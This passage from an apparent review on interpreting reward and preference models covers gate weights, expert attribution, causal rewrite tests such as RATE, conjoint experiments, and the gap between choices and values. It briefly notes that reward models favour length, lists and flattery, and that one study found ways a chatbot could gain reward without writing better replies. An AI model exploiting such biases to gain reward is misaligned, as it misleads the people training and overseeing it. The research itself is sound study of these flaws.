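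The one attribute that can have a negative weight in ArmoRM is verbosity, because of the correction. Each corrected rating includes a deduction for verbosity, so the effective weight on verbosity is its own gate weight minus the total of these deductions. The web page for the model, RLHFlow's *Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective Reward Model*, gives an example with the question "What are some synonyms for the word 'beautiful'?" The three largest effective weights are:

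| Attribute | Effective weight |
|---|---|
| Code complexity | 0.199 |
| Verbosity (HelpSteer) | −0.109 |
| Instruction following (UltraFeedback) | 0.079 |

The negative weight doesn't show that people who ask for synonyms dislike long answers. Its size depends on the λ values, which the researchers set to cancel a correlation on UltraFeedback and kept the same for every prompt.

The weight on code complexity is stranger, since the question has nothing to do with code. RLHFlow doesn't explain it. The predictor for code complexity may respond to some feature of ordinary text that people like. Another possible cause is that the weights must add up to 1. If people choose almost at random between two lists of synonyms, a model with unconstrained weights could shrink all its weights towards zero. ArmoRM can't reduce its total weight, because the sum is fixed and β is the same for every prompt.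 It can only become less confident by moving weight to attributes on which the replies score nearly the same, and code complexity may be one of them. Either way, the weight correctly describes the model's rule (claim 1), but it would be absurd to report that these users value code complexity.

The fixed total also complicates comparisons between prompts. Suppose one unit of helpfulness adds 2 to the log-odds for both a maths question and a question about dangerous chemicals, while one unit of safety adds 0.5 for the first and 6 for the second. After the weights are rescaled to add up to 1, the weight on helpfulness is 0.8 for the maths question and 0.25 for the chemicals question, although people respond to helpfulness equally in both cases. Comparing the ratio of two attributes' weights, such as those on helpfulness and correctness, avoids this problem.

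### Experts learned from choices alone

ArmoRM needs ratings on every attribute, which are expensive to collect. Newer models learn their experts directly from choices, and researchers then try to work out what each expert does. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, found that ordinary training makes this almost impossible. (The lead researcher, Yifan Wang, is not the Haoxiang Wang who worked on ArmoRM.)

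They put five experts and a gate on top of a frozen language model and trained them on SHP, a dataset of replies to Reddit posts. The trained gate gave every expert a weight close to 0.2 on every prompt, scoring 0.996 on a measure where 1 means equal weights, so the weights carried almost no information. The experts' score differences also correlated with one another at 0.59 on average.

Wang, Mu and colleagues then added three terms to the training. The first rewards the gate for concentrating each prompt's weight on a few experts, the second keeps every expert in use across the dataset, and the third penalises correlation between experts' score differences. Unlike a lasso, which removes an attribute from the model, these terms reduce an expert's weight only for some prompts. The measure of evenness fell to 0.157 and the average correlation to 0.010.

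To see whether the experts matched recognisable topics, the researchers grouped 16 subreddits into academic, professional, cooking and fiction questions, without using these groups in training. They left out two subreddits whose posts start with a standard phrase that would have revealed the topic. They labelled each expert with the most common category among the 50 validation prompts on which it had the highest weight, then looked at its top 50 prompts in the test data. With the extra terms, 84.8% of those prompts came from the expert's own category, compared with 60.8% under ordinary training. Experts trained with the extra terms were also 5.6 points more accurate in their own categories than the average expert, while ordinarily trained experts had no advantage (−0.4 points). The extra terms lowered the model's overall accuracy from 72.9% to 70.2%.

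A high gate weight still didn't mean that an expert was the best judge of a prompt. In one training run, Wang, Mu and colleagues report the accuracy and average weight of every expert in each category:

| Category | Highest-weighted expert | Its accuracy | Most accurate expert | Its accuracy | Its average weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic | Expert 0 (36%) | 65.8% | Expert 4 | 69.5% | 24% |
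| Professional | Expert 2 (55%) | 67.5% | Expert 4 | 68.8% | 25% |
| Cooking | Expert 3 (68%) | 68.4% | Expert 3 | 68.4% | 68% |
| Fiction | Expert 4 (51%) | 68.3% | Expert 4 | 68.3% | 51% |

Expert 4 predicted choices best in three of the four categories but had the highest average weight only on fiction questions. The researchers attribute most of the loss in overall accuracy to this mismatch between weights and ability.

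They also trained 20 experts on preference-700K, a larger collection that pools several public datasets, and had a language model describe the prompts on which each expert had the highest weight. One description was "asks to solve a competitive mathematics problem", and that expert was 32 points more accurate on its top prompts than the average expert. Other descriptions mentioned requests for summaries, legal advice or help with something illegal. Not all the descriptions were accurate. One expert tended to get slightly less weight on prompts that matched its description.

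These descriptions name topics rather than preferences. A weight of 0.9 on the expert for illegal requests shows that the model has classified the prompt as an illegal request, but it doesn't show whether people want the chatbot to refuse, lecture or comply. Several experts also overlap. The weights on two experts for harmful requests had a correlation of 0.96, so the weight on either one alone understates how strongly the model treats a prompt as harmful.

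In one experiment, Wang, Mu and colleagues changed the weights and observed the effect. They trained ten experts on RPR, a dataset in which the better of two replies depends on a stated criterion, such as clarity or creativity. The prompt included the criterion during training. For the test, they removed the criterion and raised the weight on the expert most associated with it. Giving that expert all the weight corrected more than 60% of the comparisons the model had got wrong. Their model beat the best alternative by 4.2 points on average over a range of weights. Raising the weight of a randomly chosen expert also changed many predictions, so part of the effect comes from having experts that differ. The experiment is strong evidence for claim 1, because changing a weight had the expected effect on the model's choices, but it isn't evidence about how people would choose.

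A further test on RPR shows how much the available experts limit what a gate can do. Wang, Mu and colleagues kept the experts of several models fixed and adjusted only the gate to fit 50 examples of a criterion. Their own model's accuracy rose by 25.8 points on average across seven criteria, and from about 30% to 81% on humour. ArmoRM's average rose by 0.6 points. On humour, it picked the wanted reply 14% of the time both before and after the adjustment.

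An accuracy of 14% is much worse than guessing, so ArmoRM consistently scored the less humorous reply higher. Negative weights could have improved accuracy by reversing that preference. With only positive weights, ArmoRM would need at least one rating that was higher for the funnier reply, and perhaps few of its 19 ratings were. The adjustment procedure was developed for models with experts learned from choices, so it may also have suited ArmoRM poorly.

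### Contribution-Contrast

If gate weights describe which prompts an expert handles, its contributions should better show how it affects decisions. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Routing Weights*, based a method called Contribution-Contrast on this idea. For each expert and each pair of replies, they multiply the gate weight by the difference between the expert's scores for the two replies. They then take the ten pairs with the largest products in absolute value and ask a language model to describe what the expert's higher-scored replies have in common.

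Descriptions based on contributions are more specific than those based on gate weights. With gate weights, one expert for Reddit prompts covers requests for "practical next-step advice for a real-world problem, often legal or medical". With contributions, one expert covers "Legal advice questions answered with statute citations and actionable steps." The second description also includes the kind of answer that gets a higher score.

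The researchers also changed the training so that the sparsity, balance and diversity terms apply to contributions instead of gate weights. They then measured how often an expert and the full model favoured the same reply in the pairs that ranked highest for that expert. On preference-700K, the two agreed 97.4% of the time, compared with 87.9% for the earlier model with its pairs chosen by gate weight. On SHP, the rates were 92.9% and 61.6%.

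Those comparisons involve two models as well as two ways of choosing pairs, so the researchers also applied three ways of choosing pairs to a single model trained on SHP. They report the first two columns of figures in the table, and the last is calculated from those two.

| Pairs chosen by | Expert and full model favour the same reply | Removing the expert reverses the decision | Other 19 experts together favour the same reply as the expert |
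|---|---|---|---|
| Gate weight | 77.9% | 8.3% | 69.6% |
| Score difference | 85.6% | 7.5% | 78.1% |
| Contribution | 93.4% | 7.9% | 85.5% |

The full model's score difference is the sum of all the experts' contributions, including the one used to choose the pairs. An expert with a large contribution will therefore often agree with the full model simply because its contribution is part of the total, so the high agreement may be automatic.

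The removal figures make it possible to separate this effect. When an expert and the full model favour the same reply, either the other experts together also favour it, or they favour the other reply but the expert outweighs them. Removing the expert reverses the decision only in the second case. Subtracting the removal figure from the agreement figure therefore gives the share of pairs in which the expert agrees with the full model but the other 19 experts would have made the same decision without it.

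So only about 8 points of the 93.4% are automatic. But the remaining 85.5 points aren't evidence that the expert determined the decisions, because the model would have made the same ones anyway. Choosing pairs by contribution instead of gate weight raises agreement by about 16 points but doesn't raise the removal figure. The whole gain comes from pairs in which most of the model already favoured the same reply.

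Those may be easy pairs, in which one reply is clearly better. On preference-700K, an expert chose the reply that people preferred in 94.4% of its highest-contribution pairs, and the other experts averaged 92.7% on the same pairs. The revised training may also encourage this agreement, because its diversity term penalises experts for making large contributions on the same pairs, whichever reply they favour, but does not discourage them from all favouring the same reply.

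Choosing pairs by contribution doesn't guarantee high agreement. When the researchers used it on a model trained with the earlier terms on gate weights, agreement was only 64.5%, and removing the expert reversed 0.2% of decisions. A model trained without any of the extra terms had 99.8% agreement, but removing the expert reversed only 0.02% of decisions. Its experts were nearly identical, so they almost always agreed and no single one mattered much. Wang, Mu and colleagues conclude that high agreement alone doesn't make experts interpretable.

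The removal figures matter more than the agreement figures because they measure an expert's effect on the model's decisions. In the main comparison, removing an expert reversed about one in 14 of its top-ranked decisions on SHP and one in 78 on preference-700K. The model combines 20 experts, so the description of any one expert rarely explains why the model chose one reply over the other, even in the pairs where that expert contributed most.

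Some of the descriptions would also be odd as statements of what people value. On preference-700K, one expert gives higher scores to "Broad, tangential exposition rather than direct answers or instruction following." People are unlikely to want tangents, and the expert may be offsetting an error in the other experts, as a suppressor does in a regression. Three of the 20 experts share the description "Exact adherence to output-format constraints", so a reader can't interpret their weights separately. The researchers advise against treating the patterns as evidence of desirable or widely shared human values.

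### Attention weights over attributes

*PrefPalette* (2025) uses attention weights, which also vary with the input, to combine 19 attributes covering cultural values and social norms of language. The paper uses the weights to compare preferences across social contexts, and reports that the attributes make the model's predictions hold up better as preferences change over time.

In ArmoRM, an effective weight multiplies a rating, so its sign shows whether a higher rating raises or lowers the score. In PrefPalette, the weights apply to internal representations, which are long lists of numbers that don't run from bad to good, and a later part of the model turns the weighted mixture into a prediction. A large attention weight on an attribute can therefore mean that a community likes or dislikes it. PrefPalette also acknowledges that nobody has checked the learned attribute dimensions against human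 annotations, so a weight may apply to something other than what its label describes.

### Context or dataset?

Even an accurate set of gate weights has two possible explanations. People may want different things in different situations, and the gate may have learned this. Or the gate may be recognising which dataset a prompt came from and applying the weights that best predict that dataset's labels. ArmoRM's gate improved results on RewardBench, which is compatible with both explanations.

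ArmoRM's training data give some support to the second explanation. Its gate learned from ten datasets with different prompts, replies and sources of judgement, and UltraFeedback supplied about a third of the pairs. UltraFeedback's preferences come from GPT-4's ratings rather than from people choosing between replies. Whoever prepared the pairs picked the winner by either GPT-4's overall score or the average of its other four ratings. If they used the average, the best weights for an UltraFeedback prompt would be roughly a quarter on each of those four ratings. A gate could learn these weights by recognizing the style of UltraFeedback prompts, and the weights would then reflect the averaging rule.

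Data from a single website can have the same problem. The four categories that Wang, Mu and colleagues recovered from SHP are groups of subreddits, each with its own voters and habits. If a gate gives cooking questions different weights, those weights may reflect what people want from a cooking answer, or what the members of one cooking forum vote for.

To tell the explanations apart, researchers would need the same kind of prompt from more than one source. Suppose a model's data contain recipe questions only from Reddit and legal questions only from paid annotators. The weight on a friendly tone is 0.4 for the recipe questions and 0.1 for the legal ones. The researchers would then have paid annotators judge replies to recipe questions and Reddit users judge replies to legal questions, with the same chatbots writing all the replies, and fit separate weights to each group of choices. The two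 explanations predict different weights for the new groups:

| Prompts and judges | If the weight depends on the topic | If the weight depends on the source |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe questions, Reddit users | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Legal questions, paid annotators | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Recipe questions, paid annotators | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Legal questions, Reddit users | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Real results would probably fall somewhere in between, and the researchers could then report how much of the variation in the weights follows the topic and how much follows the source.

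A cheaper check, which needs no new judges, is to rewrite a prompt in the style of another dataset, keep the request the same, and see whether the gate's weights change. A small change would suggest that the gate responds to the request itself. A large change would be harder to interpret, because a person who asks a question casually may want a more casual answer. Collecting people's choices on the rewritten prompts would resolve this. If the gate's weights change with the wording but the weights fitted to those choices do not, the gate is responding to the source of the prompt.

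## Testing whether an attribute causes the choice

Longer attribute lists, wider intervals and steadier penalties all reanalyze the same comparisons. Chatbots wrote the compared replies whole, and the more detailed reply usually also differed in accuracy, tone and length. These data can't show how people would have chosen if a reply had been more detailed but otherwise the same, unless the analyst assumes that the list includes everything that matters. Testing a causal claim without that assumption requires changing the attribute and seeing whether the choices change.

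### What the causal claim compares

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, define the effect of an attribute on a preference model's score. For a prompt X, Y(1) is a reply that has the attribute, and Y(0) is the same reply without it. The average effect on the score R is

average of [R(X, Y(1)) − R(X, Y(0))].

The same definition applies to claim 3, except that the outcome is the probability that people choose the reply over a given rival. Usually only one of the two versions exists, so the researcher has to produce the other.

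Reber and colleagues want two versions of "the same reply" to be identical in everything except the attribute. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) instead describes an ideal edit that changes one attribute along with any others that change as a result. In the earlier example with detail, correctness and helpfulness, the effect of detail is 0.1 under the first definition and 0.2 under the second, because the second includes the gain in helpfulness. A developer deciding whether a chatbot should write more detailed replies needs the second number.

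### Profiles with random attributes

Conjoint experiments avoid correlated attributes by assigning each option's attributes at random. Marketing researchers have used conjoint analysis since the early 1970s. In *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (2014), Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto worked out what a randomised version can show about causes.

In one experiment, 311 people each saw up to six pairs of invented candidates for US president and chose between the two in each pair. Each candidate had eight attributes: religion, college education, profession, income, ethnic background, age, military service and gender. A computer drew each attribute separately and gave every value an equal chance, so a Mormon farmer earning $5.1 million was as likely to appear as any other combination of religion, profession and income.

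These attributes allow 186,624 different candidates, and respondents rated only 3,466, so comparing two specific candidates is hopeless. Hainmueller and colleagues instead proposed the average marginal component effect, the summary at issue in the debate about majorities. For income, the calculation would go as follows:

1. Take a rich candidate and a specific opponent, and find the probability that people choose the rich candidate.
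2. Make the candidate poor, keep everything else the same, and find the probability again. The difference is the effect of income in this contest.
3. Repeat this for every combination of the other attributes and average the differences, weighting each combination by how often it occurs.

Nobody can carry out these steps directly, but randomisation makes a simple estimate possible. The researcher subtracts the share of poor candidates who were chosen from the share of rich candidates who were chosen. Each of the six income levels appeared in about 580 profiles, each with a random mix of the other seven attributes. Apart from chance differences, rich candidates were no more likely than poor ones to be veterans, lawyers or women, so none of those attributes can account for the difference in how often they were chosen.

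Randomisation sets the slope between any two listed attributes in the omitted-variable formula to zero. An analyst could therefore leave out the other seven attributes without introducing bias, and collinearity doesn't inflate the variance. The estimate doesn't assume that people add up weighted attributes, so it is still valid if they reject every candidate over 70 and then pick by profession. Because it is a difference in probabilities, it also avoids the shrinkage that affects logistic weights.

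The method assumes that earlier pairs don't affect later choices and that a profile's position on the screen doesn't matter. Researchers can partly check both assumptions by comparing the first pair with later ones and the left-hand profile with the right-hand one.

Randomisation covers only what is in the profile. The candidates' party was not among the eight attributes, so if respondents guessed it from religion or income, the measured effect of that attribute includes the effect of the guess. The same problem arises in ordinary survey experiments, which often change several things at once. Hainmueller and colleagues discuss a study of attitudes to immigration that changed an immigrant's face, name and country of origin together. Its results can't show which of these cues mattered, or whether respondents were reacting to something they inferred, such as education.

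### The effect depends on the mix

The third step averages over the other attributes, so the result depends on how often each combination of them occurs. Suppose more detail raises a reply's chance of being chosen by 20 percentage points if the reply is correct and has no effect if it is wrong. The average effect of detail is then 10 points in an experiment where half of the replies are correct and 18 points in one where 90% are correct, even though both experiments are properly randomised and the people are the same.

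Hainmueller and colleagues suggest giving every combination equal weight unless there is a good reason not to. They say researchers should always state the weights, because someone could choose weights that exaggerate a result. For chatbot replies, equal weights would mean that half of the replies are wrong and half are rude, unlike the replies users see. The alternative is to weight the combinations by how often they occur in real replies, provided the experiment included them.

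Some combinations of attributes make no sense. In a second experiment, on which immigrants the United States should admit, the researchers excluded profiles of research scientists or doctors with less than two years of college. The effect of being a scientist is then defined only among immigrants with at least two years of college. To estimate it, the analyst compares occupations within each of those education levels and averages the results. Replies have similar restrictions, since a reply can't both refuse a request and carry it out in detail.

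A conjoint experiment describes a chatbot's reply in a table of labels instead of showing its text. If a reply is labeled factually correct, people don't have to look for errors, which crowdworkers often missed in Hosking and colleagues' study. Correctness could therefore have a large effect in a conjoint experiment and a small one when people read the replies.

### Rewriting a reply, twice

Researchers usually change an attribute of a text by asking a language model to rewrite it. Reber and colleagues asked GPT-4o to make a text longer, or more positive, and to change nothing else. It changed other things anyway, for example by correcting typos.

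In one test, they took film reviews and added typos only to those that began with a vowel. They scored the reviews with a reward model (a preference model used to train chatbots). The first letter should have almost no effect on the score, while typos should lower it. These are the scores for one review:

| Version | Begins with a vowel | Typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Many | −7.6 |
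| Rewrite | No | None | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | Yes | None | −5.6 |

The original text begins with a vowel and scores 2.0 lower than the rewrite, which doesn't. But the rewriter also removed the typos, so the vowel may not explain the difference. If GPT-4o then rewrites the rewrite to restore the vowel, both texts have been through the rewriter, and their scores are the same. RATE compares these two rewrites. As Reber and colleagues added more typos, the estimates from single rewrites and from comparing reviews that do and don't begin with a vowel fell further below zero, while RATE's stayed close to zero.

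Reber and colleagues prove that the method gives the right average effect under two assumptions. The rewriter's side effects must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and they must add the same amount to the score whether or not the text has the attribute. A rewriter that fixes typos in both directions satisfies the first assumption. One that adds bullet points when it lengthens a text but not when it shortens one violates it, and part of the effect of bullet points would then be counted as an effect of length. The assumptions are sufficient conditions, and Reber and colleagues present the proof only as evidence that the method can work.

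In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) train a small network to represent attributes such as length and confidence inside a reward model, using rewrites that raise or lower each one. They handle side effects differently, with a separate training term that captures the changes all the rewrites share, so the network doesn't assign them to any named attribute.

The wording of the rewrite instruction also defines the attribute. Reber and colleagues point out that "more helpful" and "more helpful, with additional relevant information" lead to different rewrites and so measure different things. Some attributes don't apply to every text. When they had GPT-4o rewrite a neutral question about folding clothes, first to sound positive and then to sound negative, the final version described the clothes as "annoyingly the same size". They judge rewrites by reading samples, since there is no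 correct version to compare them with.

### How far edits and correlations disagree

Reber and colleagues also varied the overlap between attributes in a dataset while keeping the model the same. They scored film reviews with a program that detects positive sentiment and should respond very little to length, then selected reviews so that positive ones were increasingly likely to be long. In the most extreme selection, every positive review was long and every negative one was short, so a simple comparison of a perfect sentiment detector's scores would show the largest possible effect of length. RATE's estimate of the effect of length stayed near zero for every selection.

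With real reward models, simple comparisons gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. Reber and colleagues conclude that reward models' well-known preference for long replies may be mainly an artefact of how people have measured it. They also tested a model designed to correct several biases in another model, including a bias towards length. RATE showed less improvement on length than the simple comparison did, and signs that the new model may now penalise complexity.

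Simple comparisons are still in use. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) groups preferred answers to maths problems by length and plots the average score of each group to show how sensitive different models are to length. Longer answers may also contain more complete working, so a rising curve doesn't show that adding words raises the score.

Reward models respond somewhat to added words. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used the double-rewrite method to make replies wordier, and found that preference models favoured the wordier version 60.1% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference. They favoured replies rewritten as lists 89.5% of the time.

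### Testing the model and testing people

Most studies that edit replies test whether a reward model responds to an attribute. These tests provide evidence about the model's rule (claim 1), which is useful for a neural network because its rule can't be read off a table. But they don't show whether people's choices would change if the attribute did.

*Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley et al., 2024) tested three reward models on 15 attributes. For each pair of replies and each attribute, GPT-4o rewrote the higher-scoring reply to be worse on that attribute and the lower-scoring reply to be better on it. The researchers counted how often the edits for each attribute reversed the reward model's choice. On conversations about harmful requests, the model trained on such conversations was most sensitive to harmfulness and a few related attributes. But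 it also raised its score for a reply about betting on dog fights when GPT-4o made the reply disrespectful or incorrect.

A reversal rate depends on how close the two replies' scores were before the edit. An edit that lowers the preferred reply's score by 1 reverses the decision if the gap was 0.5 but not if it was 2. Jiang and colleagues found that the rates differed between datasets as well as between models, so a rate describes a model on a particular set of pairs.

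Newer work has mostly extended these tests on models. *DynaCF* (2026) edits the formatting, wordiness and tone of the preferred reply and measures how much the model's margin changes. *RewardExplainer* (2026) has a language model suggest reasons for a reward model's decisions and filters them with edited replies. From 50 pairs, it identified six ways in which a chatbot might gain reward without writing better replies.

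Bharadwaj and colleagues ran both kinds of test on the same edited pairs. They rewrote replies to add length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. Four reward models and three language-model judges compared the versions. The researchers also collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs per attribute and took the majority as the human choice.

The language models preferred the flattering version about 75–85% of the time, while people preferred it about half the time. On jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in more than 50% of pairs. Across all five attributes, having more of the attribute correlated at 0.36 with being chosen by a strong reward model and at −0.12 with being chosen by people. So an attribute can have a large effect on a model's choices and little or no effect on people's.

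The disagreement rates exaggerate the models' errors, though. If people are indifferent between two versions, the majority of three judgements is nearly random, and any model will disagree with it about half the time. Comparing how often models and people prefer the edited version, as in the figures for flattery, avoids this problem.

List formatting, by contrast, seems to be a real cause of people's choices. The reward models disagreed with people on only about 15% of the list pairs. If the 89.5% preference for lists also refers to the reward models, as it seems to, people must have chosen the list version in at least 74% of pairs, because the two figures can't differ by more than the disagreement rate. In a sample of the reward models' training data, people chose the structured reply 65.5% of the time when only one of the two was structured, so the training data may have understated the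 effect. But the prompts differed between the two datasets, and with 100 pairs the 74% figure is uncertain by about 8 points in either direction.

Another test on people shows why the selection of pairs matters. In *Implicature in Interaction* (2025), participants compared ordinary replies with replies from a chatbot instructed to pay attention to what users imply without saying. They chose the second kind in 196 of 290 choices (67.6%). The researchers picked the pairs after seeing ratings from an earlier experiment, and they warn that the figure doesn't estimate people's preference over all the prompts. The instruction could also have changed several attributes of a reply at once, so the result is evidence about the effect of the instruction rather than of any single attribute.

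Replacing human participants with language models doesn't solve the problem. *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (2026) compared models with people in conjoint experiments. The models came fairly close to people's choices on each attribute separately, but were less reliable at reproducing individual choices and how people combine attributes. For example, a model could match the average preference for skilled immigrants and still miss how people weigh skill against country of origin.

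### Checking a published weight

Researchers could use edited replies to check the weights of an attribute-based model. In the earlier example, a model that scored only detail gave it a weight of 0.6, although the true effect was 0.2. Suppose a researcher rewrites replies to add one unit of detail and shows people both versions of each. The weight predicts that people will choose the more detailed version 65% of the time, while the true effect implies 55%. About 200 independent judgements would usually be enough to distinguish the two rates.

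If the model has several attributes, the researcher should score both versions again on all of them and use the change in the model's total score as the prediction. An edit that adds detail may also raise the scorer's helpfulness rating, in which case the weight on detail alone would give the wrong prediction.

Even a good test of this kind can overstate an effect, because people who compare two nearly identical replies may notice a difference they would miss between two ordinary replies.

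### Attributes that nobody can change alone

A program can change some attributes exactly. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures bold text, paragraph breaks and exclamation marks by counting symbols. Deleting the symbols for bold text leaves the words unchanged, so a test of bold text doesn't need a rewriter or a correction for side effects.

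Correctness is the hardest attribute to test. Correcting a wrong reply changes its content, which may also make it longer, less confident or less welcome to the user. *CoLD* (2025), on reward models that score each step of a maths solution, separates the effect of a step's length from that of its correctness by varying length while holding correctness constant. An editor can do this by adding words to a correct step, but can't correct a wrong step without changing its content. The best available test of correctness is probably to correct many kinds of error, such as wrong dates, names and sums, and look for an effect that holds across all of them.

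Helpfulness has a similar problem because it consists of other attributes, such as relevance, detail and clarity. Two researchers could find different effects if their rewriters improved different attributes, and both results would be correct for the edits tested.

Attributes that are hard to edit can also look unimportant. DynaCF gives a pair of replies a sensitivity of zero if no valid edit is available. This is a reasonable default in training, but in a table of effects that zero would look the same as the zero for an attribute that was edited without changing the score.

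## From a rule that predicts choices to what people value

Suppose an experiment has settled the causal question for one attribute. Researchers add a hundred words to a chatbot's replies, keep the content the same, and find that people choose the longer version 55% of the time, as a weight of 0.2 on length predicts. It is tempting to conclude that people value length, but that takes three steps:

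1. The attribute causes people's choices, by about as much as its weight implies.
2. The choices express people's preferences, meaning what they would choose if they thought about it.
3. The preferences express people's values, meaning what they care about and would give as a reason.

The experiment supports the first step only. It also doesn't show how people reach their decisions, which matters for the other two steps.

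### The same choices from a different rule

In the 1950s, psychologists began fitting linear formulas to clinicians' judgements, and the formulas often predicted those judgements well. Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, warned that a formula can reproduce a judge's output without describing how the judge thinks. He took the word "paramorphic" from mineralogy, where a paramorph is a mineral whose crystal structure has changed but whose chemical composition has not.

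Suppose a person compares two replies at a time on three yes-or-no attributes. She picks the correct reply if only one is correct, the clearer one if they tie on correctness, and the friendlier one if they tie on both. A weighted sum with weights of 4 for correctness, 2 for clarity and 1 for friendliness predicts every choice she makes, because clarity and friendliness together add up to only 3. She never accepts a loss of correctness in exchange for clarity, but a reader of the weights would conclude that she does if the gain in clarity is large enough. Her rule and the weighted sum predict different choices only if the attributes have more levels. On a ten-point scale, a reply that leads by three points on clarity and trails by one on correctness would win under the weighted sum (6 against 4), but she would still reject it.

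Rules like hers are common. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between homes to rent or between films, with nine attributes for each option. They checked which of several decision rules best fitted each person's choices. The weighted sum was the best fit for only 40% of people. Simpler rules, such as considering a single attribute, fitted the rest better.

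Sometimes two rules predict almost equally well, and people's own accounts of how they judge are the only evidence that favours one of them. In *Evaluating Optimal Reference Translations* (Zouhar, Kloudová and colleagues, 2023), 11 Czech speakers rated translations of news articles, first sentence by sentence and then as whole documents. The raters said a document's worst sentences had the most influence on its overall score. The lowest sentence score predicted the document score (correlation 0.71), but the average did nearly as well (0.68). If the raters are right, a translator who wants a better score should repair the worst sentence, whereas under the averaging rule an equal improvement to any sentence would help as much.

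### Habit, haste and duty

Even a correct account of how people decide may not reveal what they want. Kleinberg et al. (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, imagine a smart pantry that tracks what its owner eats and restocks accordingly. The owner can't resist Doritos, so he has always bought only a few small bags. The pantry learns that he eats every bag it supplies and orders larger and larger ones. It predicts what he will eat very accurately, but he ends up eating far more Doritos than he wants to.

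Kleinberg et al. call this an inversion problem. The designer wants to know a mental state, such as a preference, but has data only on behaviour and must infer one from the other. They compare this to sonar, where a submarine's instruments record how long sound takes to return, and converting those times into distances requires a physical model of how sound travels in water. Inferring preferences from choices similarly requires a psychological model of how preferences turn into choices. More data of the same kind would make the pantry better at predicting snacking but still wouldn't show which snacks the owner regrets.

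Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues (2023), in *Human bias in algorithm design*, make the same argument more generally about algorithms that learn from users' behaviour, saying that they fail to reflect people's preferences when psychological biases affect their decisions.

The best evidence that Kleinberg et al. offer comes from an audit of Facebook. The algorithm that orders a user's feed predicts which posts the user will engage with, and it ranked posts by friends of a different race lower, even after the auditors controlled for how interested users were in the posts. In India, it did the same to posts by Muslim friends of Hindu users. But when the auditors asked users which posts they wanted to see, they valued posts from both groups of friends about equally. The algorithm that suggests new friends didn't show this pattern. Kleinberg et al. attribute the difference to attention, because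 people scroll through a feed almost automatically but think before they add a friend. In a related laboratory experiment, time pressure seemed to increase the bias.

Paid annotators also work quickly, so haste could affect the weights learned from their choices in the same way. Researchers could test this by randomly giving annotators 10, 30 or 90 seconds per pair. Suppose the weight on list formatting is 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3 in the three groups, while the weight on correctness stays at 0.5. The steady weight on correctness would suggest that the groups chose equally consistently, so about half of the ten-second weight on formatting would be due to haste. But this experiment wouldn't show whether the formatting weight would stay near 0.3 or fall to zero if people had all the time they wanted.

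Kleinberg et al. discuss the same difficulty for social media. They suggest comparing more automatic behaviour, such as clicking, with more deliberate behaviour, such as reading an article to the end, and surveying a small sample of users about what they want. But they point out that a less biased measure is still biased, and that extrapolating beyond the observed range requires a mathematical model of automatic behaviour, which psychologists mostly haven't built.

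Slow choices aren't always better evidence, either. Kleinberg et al. acknowledge that automatic responses can be better than deliberate ones when people have had a lot of practice in a predictable setting. For example, an experienced programmer may rightly dislike a piece of code at first glance, then talk herself out of it.

Choices can also differ from preferences for good reasons. In *Rational Fools* (1977), the economist Amartya Sen criticised the practice of inferring people's preferences, and with them their welfare, directly from their choices. People sometimes act out of what he called commitment, choosing an option they expect to be worse for them because they think they ought to. Suppose a company's guidelines tell annotators to choose replies that send users with medical questions to a doctor. An annotator follows the guidelines, and "refers the user to a doctor" gets a large weight,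 even though he would much rather get a direct answer himself. His choices do reflect that he values doing the job he agreed to do, but that value isn't in the table.

### Signs and means

The third step can fail even when people choose carefully and for themselves. In the opening example, people might choose longer replies because they take length as a sign of effort. A long letter takes time to write, so length is a reasonable clue to a person's effort. A chatbot can produce a thousand words as easily as a hundred, but readers may still apply the rule they learned from letters.

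To test this, researchers could give annotators the information that length stands in for. One group would compare replies as usual, and another would also see how many of the user's questions each reply answers. If the weight on length is 0.2 in the first group and about zero in the second, the first group was using length as a sign of thoroughness. Both groups may care equally about thorough answers. A chatbot trained on the first group's weight would learn to write longer replies, and length would then become a worse sign of thoroughness.

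People may also value an attribute only as a means to something else. Suppose citations have a learned weight of 0.3 because people prefer replies they can check. Citations then help only if they lead to real sources that support the claims. Invented citations might get the same weight from annotators who don't follow the links, although those annotators would be angry to find out. It isn't wrong to say that these people value citations, but the statement would mislead a developer if it left out the purpose.

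Most attributes on published lists are probably means to an end. People usually want detail and readability because they help them cook a meal or understand a diagnosis. Whether the meal turned out well is closer to what they care about, but nobody can score that from the text of a reply.

### What people say about their own weights

A direct way to check a weight is to ask people how much the attribute mattered to them, but early results were discouraging. Slovic and Lichtenstein (1971), in *Comparison of Bayesian and Regression Approaches to the Study of Information Processing in Judgment*, reviewed studies that compared judges' descriptions of their own weights with fitted weights. Judges tended to overstate the importance of minor attributes and understate how heavily they relied on a few major ones.

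Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements. In one of their studies, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. The pair on the far right won 40% of the time and the pair on the far left 12%. No shopper mentioned position as a reason. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that when people explain their choices, they often give whatever reason seems plausible.

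The stockings are also a counterexample to the argument that people value an attribute if it influences their choices. Position influenced the choices, and a model with position as an attribute would give it a substantial weight, but nobody values a pair of stockings for being on the right.

Morris and colleagues criticise the older comparisons of weights for assuming that everyone used a weighted sum. If a person accurately reported considering only one attribute, their report would look wrong under the wrong model. In their own experiments, Morris and colleagues found the decision rule that best fitted each person and compared the weights from that model with the weights the person reported. The observers in the last column of the table were other people, who saw all of someone's choices, guessed that person's weights, and earned a bonus for accuracy. The figures for observers are calculated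 from the differences that Morris and colleagues report.

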